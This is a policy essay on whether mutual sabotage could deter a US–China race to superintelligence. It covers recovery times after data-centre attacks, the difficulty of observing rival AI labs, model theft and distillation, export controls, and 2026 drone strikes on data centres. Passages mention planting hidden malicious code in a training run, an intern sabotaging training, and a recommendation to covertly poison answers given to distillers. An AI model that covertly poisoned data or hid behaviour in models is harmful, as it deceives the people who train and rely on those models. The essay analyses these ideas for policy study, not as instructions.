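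An American planner would have a similar problem in China. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that in 2023 the country had 633 hyperscale and large data centres, along with 60 "intelligent computing" centres and 14 national supercomputing centres. Most of the 633 presumably store files and run websites, so the 60 are a better guide to how many sites mattered for AI, though that count is three years old.

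Wildeford and Delaney add that owners can rebuild data centres, and that developers could move training elsewhere or spread it over many locations. But Delaney also notes that computing is very centralised at present. The two sides disagree partly because MAIM's proponents describe the industry as it is now, while their critics describe what it could become after a year or two of fearing sabotage.

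Some American strategists want to bring about that change deliberately. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, urge the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that an enemy would gain less by attacking it. They took the idea from the steps that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr similarly proposes hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the system. If Washington followed this advice, it would reduce the vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

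### Saved copies and Stuxnet

Attacks on software have limits too. Developers closely monitor a model's performance and save copies of it during training. Abecassis argues that interference would probably show up well before training was complete, and that the developer could then go back to the last good copy. The developer would lose the work done since that copy and the time it took to find the fault.

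This assumes that the developer can tell which copy is good. Delaney points out that China might insert malicious code into an American training run, or merely claim to have, and that the Americans might then not trust their own model with military work. Such a bluff would take almost no effort, and it would be hard to disprove because nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a large model contains no hidden behaviour.

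The best-known case of sabotage by software is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Abecassis cites an estimate that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. He expects an attack on AI hardware to face more obstacles, because the machines differ from one another, several organisations run them, and operators who noticed the attack could switch off the power. The machines do differ between companies. Epoch AI reports that Google fills its sites with chips of its own design and Amazon does much the same, while Meta and Microsoft rely mainly on Nvidia.

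Sabotage could do more damage than that 11%, because Stuxnet's makers wanted the worm to stay hidden and so had it break things slowly. An attacker who didn't mind being noticed could try to break much more at once, and a single site with one type of chip and one operator is a more uniform target than the industry as a whole. Stuxnet is better evidence about covert sabotage, the first step after espionage on MAIM's escalation ladder, than about open attacks. It was one of the most sophisticated covert operations of its kind on record, yet it damaged a minority of its targets, and Iran went on enriching uranium.

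### How long recovery would take

The effect of such losses depends on how fast the industry is growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. This estimate covers only new chips, but when additions grow at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at about the same rate.

Suppose, then, that the stock of computing doubles every *T* months and an attack destroys a fraction *f* of it. The victim might lose revenue and customers as well as chips, so that growth resumes at the old rate but from the smaller base. Getting back to the level before the attack then takes

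*T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *f*)) months.

Alternatively, the chips already on order might arrive as planned, since the attack did not touch the factories. Recovery then takes only

*T* × log₂(1 + *f*) months.

With *T* at nine months, the results are:

| Share destroyed | Growth resumes from the smaller base | Planned deliveries continue |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.5 months | 1.4 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 5.3 months |
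| 90% | 30 months | 8.3 months |

A doubling time of ten months instead of nine would lengthen every figure by a ninth. The right-hand column cannot exceed nine months, even if the attacker destroys everything, because the industry expects to install as much in the next nine months as it has now.

These are the times needed to regain the old level of computing, but by then the victim would have expected to be well beyond it. In the first case, a country that loses half its computing stays nine months behind its original schedule permanently. In the second, it starts nine months behind, but the shortfall matters less as its total computing grows, and after a year and a half it is less than two months behind.

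If computing were all that mattered, an attacker would have to destroy 37% of the stock in the first case and 59% in the second to cause the six-month delay in Delaney's forecast. Destroying the five largest American sites would fall far short of that. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the five sites amount to a little under a fifth of that share. Replacing them would take between two and three months.

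The arithmetic leaves out some factors that would make the damage worse and others that would reduce it. It treats all computing as interchangeable, but a developer that loses the one site where it was training a model may be set back far more than the national total suggests. It assumes that new chips would have a site with power and cooling ready. It also counts only one attack, though a determined saboteur could return once the victim had rebuilt. On the other hand, it ignores what would survive a fire, including the researchers, their methods and the saved copies of their models. A company could also make up much of the loss overnight by taking chips away from paying customers.

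The largest omission is the chip supply, since both formulas assume that the factories keep working. An attacker who stopped chip deliveries would halt growth for as long as the stoppage lasted, without damaging any existing site. For an industry that expects to double within a year, a long blockade of new chips would do more harm than losing its five biggest sites. The supply chain is therefore Hendrycks and Khoja's best evidence for vulnerability, though interfering with it on that scale would be a very different act from tampering with a training run.

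### Whether a delay would deter anyone

Delay alone might deter even a determined state, though Abecassis doubts it, because a state seeking dominance needs a lead as well as a finished system. By Raschka's figures, a three-month delay might erase the present American lead. If each country could erase the other's lead whenever one opened up, neither could expect to win by racing, and a sensible government might stop funding the attempt.

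But that is roughly the delay China would get from destroying the five largest data centres in the United States, if lost computing translated directly into lost progress. China would catch up, but only by openly attacking American soil. The United States could then try the same against China, and both countries might continue at a slower pace for years, each having sabotaged the other without deterring it.

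Timing is also a problem for the theory, because sabotage is most useful early, when the lead is small and the attacker has the least evidence that it is necessary. Once recursion has sped up the leader's research tenfold, the leader makes 30 months of progress in three. Stopping its work for three months then lets a rival still working at the old speed recover only three of those 30 months, though a rival with its own recursion could recover them all.

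The spending on protection that Hendrycks and Khoja describe would slow a bid for AI dominance, but it would also make later threats of sabotage less effective, because a hardened project is harder to disable.

### What satellites and open models reveal

A saboteur must first be able to find the project and tell what it is. Finding it has become fairly easy. Huawei publishes little about Horinger, for example, so Epoch's analysts relied largely on overhead images. They saw crews clearing the land in images from October 2023. They judged that the first building was running by June 2025 because the spinning fans on its cooling towers had left streaks of colour in the picture, and parked cars were a clue at another building. They estimated 170 megawatts of power for computing from the cooling equipment and other evidence.

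Estimating computing capacity from power was much less certain. The analysts had to estimate which Huawei chips were inside, and they relied on a report that racks in the surrounding district were about 76% full. Still, a small research group did this analysis with seven high-resolution commercial images. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources, so both governments can presumably do at least as well.

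The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes more systematically what satellite images can show. An analyst can identify the main halls, electrical substations, backup generators and cooling equipment, and can follow construction from month to month. Its case studies in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis found discrepancies between what companies announced and what was happening at the sites. The images can't show the chips or what is running on them.

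Smaller sites are harder to recognise, particularly inside existing buildings. The Federation concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because they stand out, but smaller ones can still hold a lot of computing. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, 50 megawatts would support about 59,000 H100-equivalents, roughly three-quarters of the 80,000 at a Google site in Nebraska that was the world's largest in August 2024. At Horinger's ratio, it would support only about 24,000. The country with better chips can therefore hide more computing at a site that uses the same amount of power.

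Locating a data centre does not reveal what it is used for. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia that could eventually draw about a gigawatt. The company plans to use the chips for inference (running finished models for users) and currently has no plan to train models on them. An American analyst looking at the finished building would see an enormous AI project, but would have to rely on the company's statements or a spy to learn whether it was training models there.

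When Chinese developers release a model's weights, American researchers can download the model, test it for as long as they like and study how its makers built it. Satellites can't provide comparable information. But a release shows only what the developer could do some months earlier and was willing to publish. A project that its owners hoped would bring dominance is the one they would be least likely to release.

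### The observability problem

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, thinks these gaps could wreck MAIM. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) he gives four reasons why each country might fail to see the other's progress in time:

1. *Poor proxies.* Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to count, but better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much.
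2. *Speed.* Progress may come in bursts, faster than an intelligence agency can collect information and make sense of it.
3. *Dispersal.* A dozen or more American laboratories work on frontier models, many at several locations, and a watcher has to cover them all.
4. *The danger in spying itself.* An agent who steals secrets to monitor a project can also use them to catch up, and the victim cannot tell which is happening.

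An agency might therefore miss a real breakthrough or mistake something harmless for one. Arnold gives the example of Washington mistaking a Chinese stockpile of advanced chips for a superintelligence project when Beijing is only building a national cloud service. DeepSeek's plans for Inner Mongolia come close to matching this example. Arnold also describes how fear of error could reinforce itself, leading either side to strike first because it thinks the other is about to.

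Arnold's main evidence is DeepSeek's R1 model, which appeared in January 2025. The company had developed it with much less money and infrastructure than comparable American models needed, which it credited partly to better algorithms. Counting Chinese chips had not prepared senior US officials for it. Arnold quotes a report in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations professed to be surprised.

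The episode supports Arnold's first point better than the others. It shows that a country can get further than its hardware suggests, and that officials in Washington can overlook this. But DeepSeek published the model rather than hiding it, and Americans learned what it could do within days. The politicians' surprise also doesn't prove that the intelligence agencies knew nothing, since warnings often fail to reach the people who need them. And R1 helped a trailing country catch up, which is much less frightening than a leader pulling away. Defenders of MAIM should still worry about how late the news came, because if R1 had been a dangerous system, its rivals would have found out from the launch.

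The disagreement on the second point is about how long a takeoff would take. Arnold mentions the possibility of minutes, hours or days, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect months to years. Even months to years would not help much if nobody could tell that the takeoff had begun.

### Seeing inside a laboratory

In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of the paper says that a recursion would be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage." It probably would not be discernible from above, because the AIs doing the research would run on the same machines that would otherwise answer customers' questions or train the next product, and the building would use about the same amount of power either way. To tell the difference, a rival would need a source inside the company or access to its networks.

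Even with that access, the evidence might be hard to interpret. Abecassis notes that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at a given task, such as finding flaws in software. They also keep improving models after the main training run, sometimes by a lot, with further training or better tools. A spy who stole everything would get the developer's own estimate, which might be wrong. AI systems also already speed up AI research by degrees, so there may be no particular day when a spy could report that the recursion had started.

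Even so, a good source who knew how many chips a company had set aside for automated research, and how much of the work its human researchers still did, could form a sensible view of how far along the company was. Intelligence agencies have often managed with less. But Mazarr finds it hard to imagine such an estimate persuading a president or a general secretary to risk a war.

### Threats without inspections, inspections without threats

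The proposal to win inspections by threatening sabotage is circular in the way Abecassis identified. A state that can't see inside its rival's laboratories needs inspectors to make its threat credible, but the rival has no reason to admit them until the threat is credible.

Abecassis sees one possible solution. A state could threaten something it can already see, such as an ordinary data centre or an asset unrelated to AI, and keep up the threat until the rival opened its laboratories to inspection. He says this kind of blackmail appears to be unprecedented, and he expects states to resist it. He also warns that inspections won by coercion would need very close scrutiny before anyone could trust them.

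Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the wider complaint applies to any race to superintelligence. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any such race dangerous, and would push states towards early or mistaken attacks even if nobody had proposed a deterrence regime. MAIM, they say, at least offers ways to reduce the danger. This is reasonable as a comparison between policies, and critics who prefer another arrangement should explain how it would cope with the same poor visibility. But it doesn't support the claim that MAIM already exists. If rivals can't see each other clearly, Hendrycks and Khoja's own reasoning predicts panicky attacks rather than stable restraint.

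Their other answer does more to resolve the circularity. They say deterrence can begin with what each country can do alone and grow into a system of inspection later. Spying doesn't require the other side's consent, so a state could use what its agents and satellites provide to make a rough threat, then bargain for something better. This gradual approach avoids the circularity, provided the initial intelligence and threat are good enough to build on.

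For now, monitoring supports only some threats. A government can see a rival's large data centres, so it could credibly threaten to act if they grew beyond a certain size. Abecassis would rather set the limit on data centres, or on the factories that make advanced chips, because others can watch them. But both countries are building such sites as fast as they can, and any limit strict enough to matter would now apply to much of the industry in each. Recursive AI self-improvement, which MAIM is mainly meant to deter, is much harder to see.

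### Unequal exposure

China can probably see more of American AI projects than the United States can see of Chinese ones. American companies announce their sites, file for permits and talk to reporters. Arnold calls their security "shockingly lax", though he sees signs of improvement, and Delaney expects it to be too weak to stop China from following technical work inside the laboratories. The large number of American laboratories gives Chinese intelligence more to track but also more ways in. Chinese firms have close ties to a state that can watch its own citizens with few legal limits, and Arnold judges these firms much harder to infiltrate. The United States makes up for this mainly through the supply of open models.

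The United States would recover faster from an attack. The nine-month doubling time is a global figure, driven mostly by companies that can buy from Nvidia or design their own chips. Chinese developers depend heavily on Huawei, which is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need in large quantities. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's usable supply of this memory at 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. China has less AI computing to lose but would take much longer to replace it. An attack that set an American developer back a few months might set a Chinese one back a year or two.

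The two countries also differ in what they can physically reach. Drones have hit data centres in other wars in 2026, but Tennessee and Inner Mongolia are both far from any front line. American bombers could reach Inner Mongolia. China has few non-nuclear weapons that could reach Tennessee, so it would have to rely on hackers and agents, whose work tends to cause shorter delays. Its most effective physical target is Taiwan's chip factories, about 130 kilometres away across the Taiwan Strait, which make most of the chips that American data centres are waiting for. Cutting off that supply would slow American AI more than anything short of nuclear weapons, but it would mean a war over Taiwan, and "Superintelligence Strategy" sets out MAIM's escalation ladder to give states many milder options to try first.

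## Has either country sabotaged or deliberately slowed the other's AI development?

As of early December 2026, no public report describes either government sabotaging the other's AI training runs or data centres. The record consists mostly of theft, hacking that looks like preparation for war, and export controls. An act counts as maiming only if it is meant to set back a rival's project, and it deters only if the rival could have avoided it by behaving differently. Most of what the two countries have done to each other fails at least one of these tests.

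### Stolen files

Over about a year from May 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account. The files were about the hardware and software Google uses to train large models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). During that year Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own Chinese company. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's badge at Google to make it look as though he was in the office while he promoted the new company in China, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The company wrote in one document of the need to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

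In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, as the charge requires. Chhabria let the theft convictions stand and sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison. The American government nevertheless sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to the case in October, Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

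The evidence in this case is unusually good because both a jury and a judge examined it, and it supports a charge of theft for private gain. Nothing was sabotaged, since Google kept its files and continued training models.

### Copying models by questioning them

Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a more capable one. American companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using distillation to build competing models.

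In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking this rule: DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, and it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) puts the peak at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 a day per account, which suggests automated collection. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on the replies.

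The American government made the accusation official on 8 September, when the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency), CISA (which is responsible for civilian cyber defence) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies and judged that they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

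The companies' own logs are the main evidence for the largest numbers, and Anthropic has a commercial interest. Moonshot has said that the improvements in Kimi K3 came from changes to the model's design, not from distillation. But Chinese researchers have openly described distilling American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. The official documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but they contain no instruction to distil American models. This is better evidence that Beijing tolerates the copying than that it directs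 it.

People disagree about how much difference the copying makes. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

### Spoiling the answers

The September advisory contains the closest thing to sabotage that either government has openly endorsed. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, the agencies recommended that American companies subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect malicious distillation, to make the responses less useful as training data. A Chinese developer who trained on them would get a worse model and might not know why, as with the covert sabotage on MAIM's escalation ladder.

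Two American legal scholars, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, had already asked in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data China uses to develop AI. They concluded that data poisoning would probably not amount to a use of force. It might still be unlawful intervention if it was meant to coerce China, but they thought a carefully designed operation could avoid that too. They treated this as a theoretical option and said they were not advocating it.

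Their proposal would have required breaking into Chinese systems, whereas the advisory concerns answers that a Chinese company collects from an American one in violation of its terms of use. Any developer can avoid the bad data by not collecting those answers, so the measure discourages copying but has no effect on a Chinese laboratory that trains its models without American help, however dangerous its project is. The agencies only recommended the technique, and a company that adopted it would have good reason not to disclose it.

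American defences against distillation seem to have slowed at least one Chinese project. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Z.AI (Zhipu) missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective.

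Washington has also made a threat about copying that fits the textbook definition of deterrence. Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, defended ordinary distillation in July but called large-scale covert copying "unacceptable", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that if Chinese firms stole intellectual property, the government would consider sanctions and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. A Chinese developer can avoid those penalties by not copying, and American companies can check their own logs for signs of it. The threat may have had some effect, since one person told Reuters that Chinese developers had since asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

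The government had not carried out Bessent's threat by mid-October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, noted that no Chinese laboratory had been added to the Entity List over distillation, although Anthropic was still reporting industrial-scale attempts. This weakens the threat. The threat also concerns how Chinese companies obtain their abilities, so it would not apply to a company that began an intelligence recursion with its own methods.

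### Whether theft is a form of maiming

A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay called weight theft a maiming attack. That description is reasonable, because theft narrows the gap between the two countries by bringing the trailing one up to the leader's level, just as sabotage narrows it by setting the leader back.

But theft and sabotage have different effects on the leader's decision to build. Take a state that values dominance at *V* and expects its finished system to be worth a further *U* in ordinary use, even if rivals have the same thing. The project costs *c*. Sabotage that succeeds with probability *p* destroys both kinds of value, so the project pays on average only when

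(1 − *p*) × (*U* + *V*) > *c*.

Theft with the same chance of success removes only the dominance, so the project pays whenever

*U* + (1 − *p*) × *V* > *c*.

If *U* alone exceeds the cost, a developer has no reason to stop building just because its work will be stolen. American developers act as if this is true for them. They know Chinese companies copy them but keep building because they expect customers to pay.

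Theft also does nothing to prevent the second danger in the MAIM argument, that the builder loses control of its system, because it creates another copy of that system. And if narrowing the gap is enough to make something a maiming attack, distillation and reading a rival's published research count too. By that standard, MAIM would have been in force since Chinese engineers first read American papers, even if neither country had been deterred from anything.

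### Access to power grids and clocks

Since 2023, American agencies have accused Volt Typhoon, a group they link to the Chinese state, of hiding in the networks of American utilities and transport companies. Vish (2026), in *Cyber Redlines and China*, classifies these intrusions as preparation for sabotage because the systems have no espionage value. Hackers in a water plant's control system could learn little but could shut the plant down. Other Chinese campaigns look more like ordinary spying. In August 2025, CISA and its partners described one that had gained long-term access to networks around the world to feed what they called global espionage systems.

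China publicly denies responsibility for Volt Typhoon. But The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had come close to admitting the intrusions at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, and that the Americans present took their remarks as a warning about support for Taiwan. If the Americans understood the remarks correctly, China had put itself in a position to do serious damage and let the United States know it. That would be the closest thing in the record to the signalling that MAIM requires, although the warning concerned Taiwan rather than AI.

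China could use the same kind of access against AI, since hackers already inside the company that supplies a data centre's electricity might be able to cut its power. The effect would probably be brief, because some of the largest American sites generate part of their own power and the developer could restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. The attack would delay the developer by roughly the length of the outage, plus any time needed to repair equipment.

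In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security made a similar accusation against the NSA. It said American hackers had been attacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's official time, since 2022. They had allegedly begun with staff members' phones, moved on to the centre's computers using stolen passwords, and later used 42 specialised tools against its internal network. Banks, power grids and communications networks rely on accurate time. The ministry said the hackers had also tried to reach a high-precision timing system so that they could disrupt it later. If so, they were spying and also preparing for sabotage. The evidence came from Chinese agencies alone, and American officials did not address the details.

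The accusation sounds plausible, given the NSA's mission, and the two cases are very similar. Each government says the other has gained access to civilian systems that would matter in a war, but neither says AI was the target.

### The nearest things to an attack on AI

DeepSeek restricted new registrations in late January 2025, as its R1 model was attracting worldwide attention, and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. Chinese state media reported that the traffic came from American IP addresses. The addresses are weak evidence of American responsibility, because attackers routinely work from hijacked computers in other countries. The attacks disrupted a service for users, and nobody reported damage to a training run.

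The best-known sabotage of a training run was blamed on an intern, not a foreign government. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. It denied rumours that the intern had disrupted thousands of chips and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars, and later sued the intern for about $1.1 million. If an intern could interfere with training at one of China's largest technology companies, a foreign agent with similar access presumably could too, though the modest sum ByteDance sought is a reason to doubt that the damage would be large.

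China has also questioned whether American chips could be sabotaged remotely. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said American experts had revealed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches.

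The regulator had some reason to ask. A bill introduced in Congress that May would have required exported AI chips to be able to verify their location. In August, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed trackers in some server shipments to catch smugglers. But those trackers can't turn off a chip, and the regulator offered no public evidence of a shutoff switch.

A remote off switch would be ideal for MAIM because it could disable a project without destroying anything, and the attacker could turn the chips back on if the rival backed down. But it would only work on a country that kept buying the chips. In the weeks after the summons, Chinese officials discouraged companies from using the H20, which gave Huawei a larger market. Suspicion of a backdoor may therefore have slowed Chinese developers a little at first but made them less vulnerable to the United States in the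 long run.

### American chip controls

The United States has done far more to slow Chinese AI through export controls than through any known act of sabotage. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. It also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips. The stated aim was to keep China from using the technology for weapons programmes, military modernisation and mass surveillance.

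Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had described a broader goal. He said Washington used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Under MAIM, the controls would therefore count as part of a bid for dominance, and China would be the country with a reason to respond.

Since then the rules have changed repeatedly, and not always in the same direction:

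| Date | Change | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the best AI chips and for chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Extension to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall within the earlier limits | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licences for the weaker H20 | Tighter |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, with 15% of the revenue going to the American government | Looser |
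| December 2025–January 2026 | Sales of the much stronger H200 allowed case by case, with a 25% cut for the government | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for large amounts of computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad | Tighter |

Nvidia was to pay the US government in return for the 2025 relaxations of chip controls. Washington did not ask China to slow its AI projects or open them to inspection in exchange for better chips. One would expect such demands if it were using the controls to enforce a red line.

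The November rule closed a gap in the earlier ones. Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the new rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, while Trump was in Shenzhen for a summit at which he was due to meet Xi. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, which the Commerce Department will decide case by case.

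### What the controls have cost China

The two countries' largest data centers show the gap in chip quality. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 in Tennessee gets about 1,180 H100-equivalents from each megawatt its computing equipment draws, while Huawei's site at Horinger gets about 480. Huawei's chips would probably be worse than Nvidia's even without the 2022 rules, because Huawei started behind. But without the rules, Chinese companies could have bought Nvidia's chips.

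The rule on overseas computing may cause longer delays. One person told Reuters that Z.AI had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year, but that the rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times. After two such releases, it would be at least a year behind its old schedule. By the arithmetic for lost computing, an attacker would have to destroy more than a third of a country's AI chips to cause even a six-month delay. If the Moonshot estimate is right, Washington may be able to delay one of China's best developers by at least that long with a licensing rule.

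That estimate is a worst case from people Reuters did not name. A company that releases models half as often may improve each one more. Z.AI has already shown one way to reduce the damage. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and said that a new design let the model match others three or four times its size.

The delays will not affect all Chinese developers equally. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks China's AI industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Each new control therefore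 gives China another reason to remove the supply-chain weakness that MAIM relies on.

The controls have also encouraged the copying that Washington complains about. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can ask an American model one expensive question and reuse the answer many times.

### China's controls

China also has leverage over the supply chain through rare earths, metals used in chipmaking equipment and many electronic parts. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths. It would review applications case by case if the intended use was in advanced chips or in AI with military potential. After Trump and Xi met three weeks later, China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended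 a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

This episode is the best example so far of one country using the other's technological weakness as leverage. China announced new rules that would hurt the United States, the United States changed a policy, and China then put the rules on hold. MAIM's defenders can reasonably cite this as evidence that Washington responds to pressure on its supply chain. But the bargain was about trade and export controls, and the United States did not agree to slow any AI project.

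A year later China turned to AI itself, proposing on 16 October 2026 to add 40 items to its list of controlled technologies, 23 of them involving AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence, and exporters had to start registering all of them immediately, before the draft became final. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the list that imposed such a requirement while still in draft. It thinks Beijing wants better information before deciding what to license.

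China's draft AI export rules would do little to slow American laboratories, which lead in most of the technologies concerned. They could have a greater effect on what Washington can learn from open Chinese models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. If Beijing later restricted open-source releases, the United States would lose one of its best sources of information about Chinese projects.

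### Whether export controls count as maiming

American chip controls are meant to hold back Chinese AI, but they are weak as deterrence because they apply whether or not China shows restraint. They give China a reason not to bid for dominance only to the extent that they would hurt it more if it did. A company that wants chips for a shopping assistant needs the same licence as one that plans an intelligence recursion, so the controls hurt China in either case. No American rule provides for lifting them if Beijing promises never to seek superintelligence.

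The November rule affects a bid for dominance slightly more than other AI development, because it applies to large amounts of computing and such a bid would presumably need the biggest training runs. Making the bid harder to carry out is a sort of deterrence by denial. The rule would also make an ordinary commercial flagship harder to build, as Z.AI is discovering.

The opposing view is that export controls are the mildest form of the same contest. They are meant to slow a rival's AI, and the country that imposes them gives up sales. Over four years, Washington has extended them from chips and equipment to memory and rented computing. If Washington learned that China was using AI to develop better AI autonomously, tightening the controls would be an obvious first response, well before anyone considered hacking a power plant.

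Most of this is true, and it shows that the United States is willing to slow China's AI at some cost to its own companies. But an escalation ladder should give the rival chances to back down, and Washington has never said which Chinese AI project would lead it to tighten the controls or what China could do to have them lifted. It loosened them in 2025 in exchange for a share of Nvidia's revenue, while Chinese developers were catching up quickly, which is hard to describe as escalation. The controls could become part of a deterrence regime if Washington attached such conditions to them, but until then they are better evidence of a race than of deterrence.

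### Abecassis's question

Abecassis asked in the MIRI essay why threats and sabotage beyond export controls were not yet visible, and little has changed since. The new threats and countermeasures concern copying. Neither government has publicly threatened to attack the other's AI projects if they become too capable.

Some sabotage may have happened in secret. Corn and Jensen say that doctored software the United States supplied to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s led to a major pipeline disaster. The story became public only much later, and some historians doubt that there was an explosion. A similar operation against an AI training run today might stay hidden as long, especially if the victim preferred not to admit it. The public record is therefore better evidence about threats than about sabotage, although governments could also make threats privately.

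Abecassis suggested that researchers identify the circumstances, "not yet in effect", in which they would expect either country to start deterring the other. Drones hit several data centres in other conflicts in 2026, but the attackers were already at war.

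## What do the 2026 attacks on data centres in other wars show?

Spies and hackers have targeted data centres for years, but no country had deliberately carried out a physical attack on a commercial one in wartime until 1 March 2026, according to an article from Georgia Tech. By the end of October, Iran, Russia and Ukraine had all done so. Physical destruction is just below wider war on MAIM's escalation ladder. The attacks offer the first real evidence of how well large computing sites survive physical attack, and of how states behave when their own sites are vulnerable.

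### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran's military and senior leaders in February. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Desmarais (2026) reports that Amazon said a third site, in Bahrain, was also damaged, though the drone there may only have exploded nearby. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judges it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the Emirati sites, because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target.

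Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that the strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and that the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. In September, more than six months later, Amazon said it could not restore the resources and data that it had hosted only at two of the sites. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

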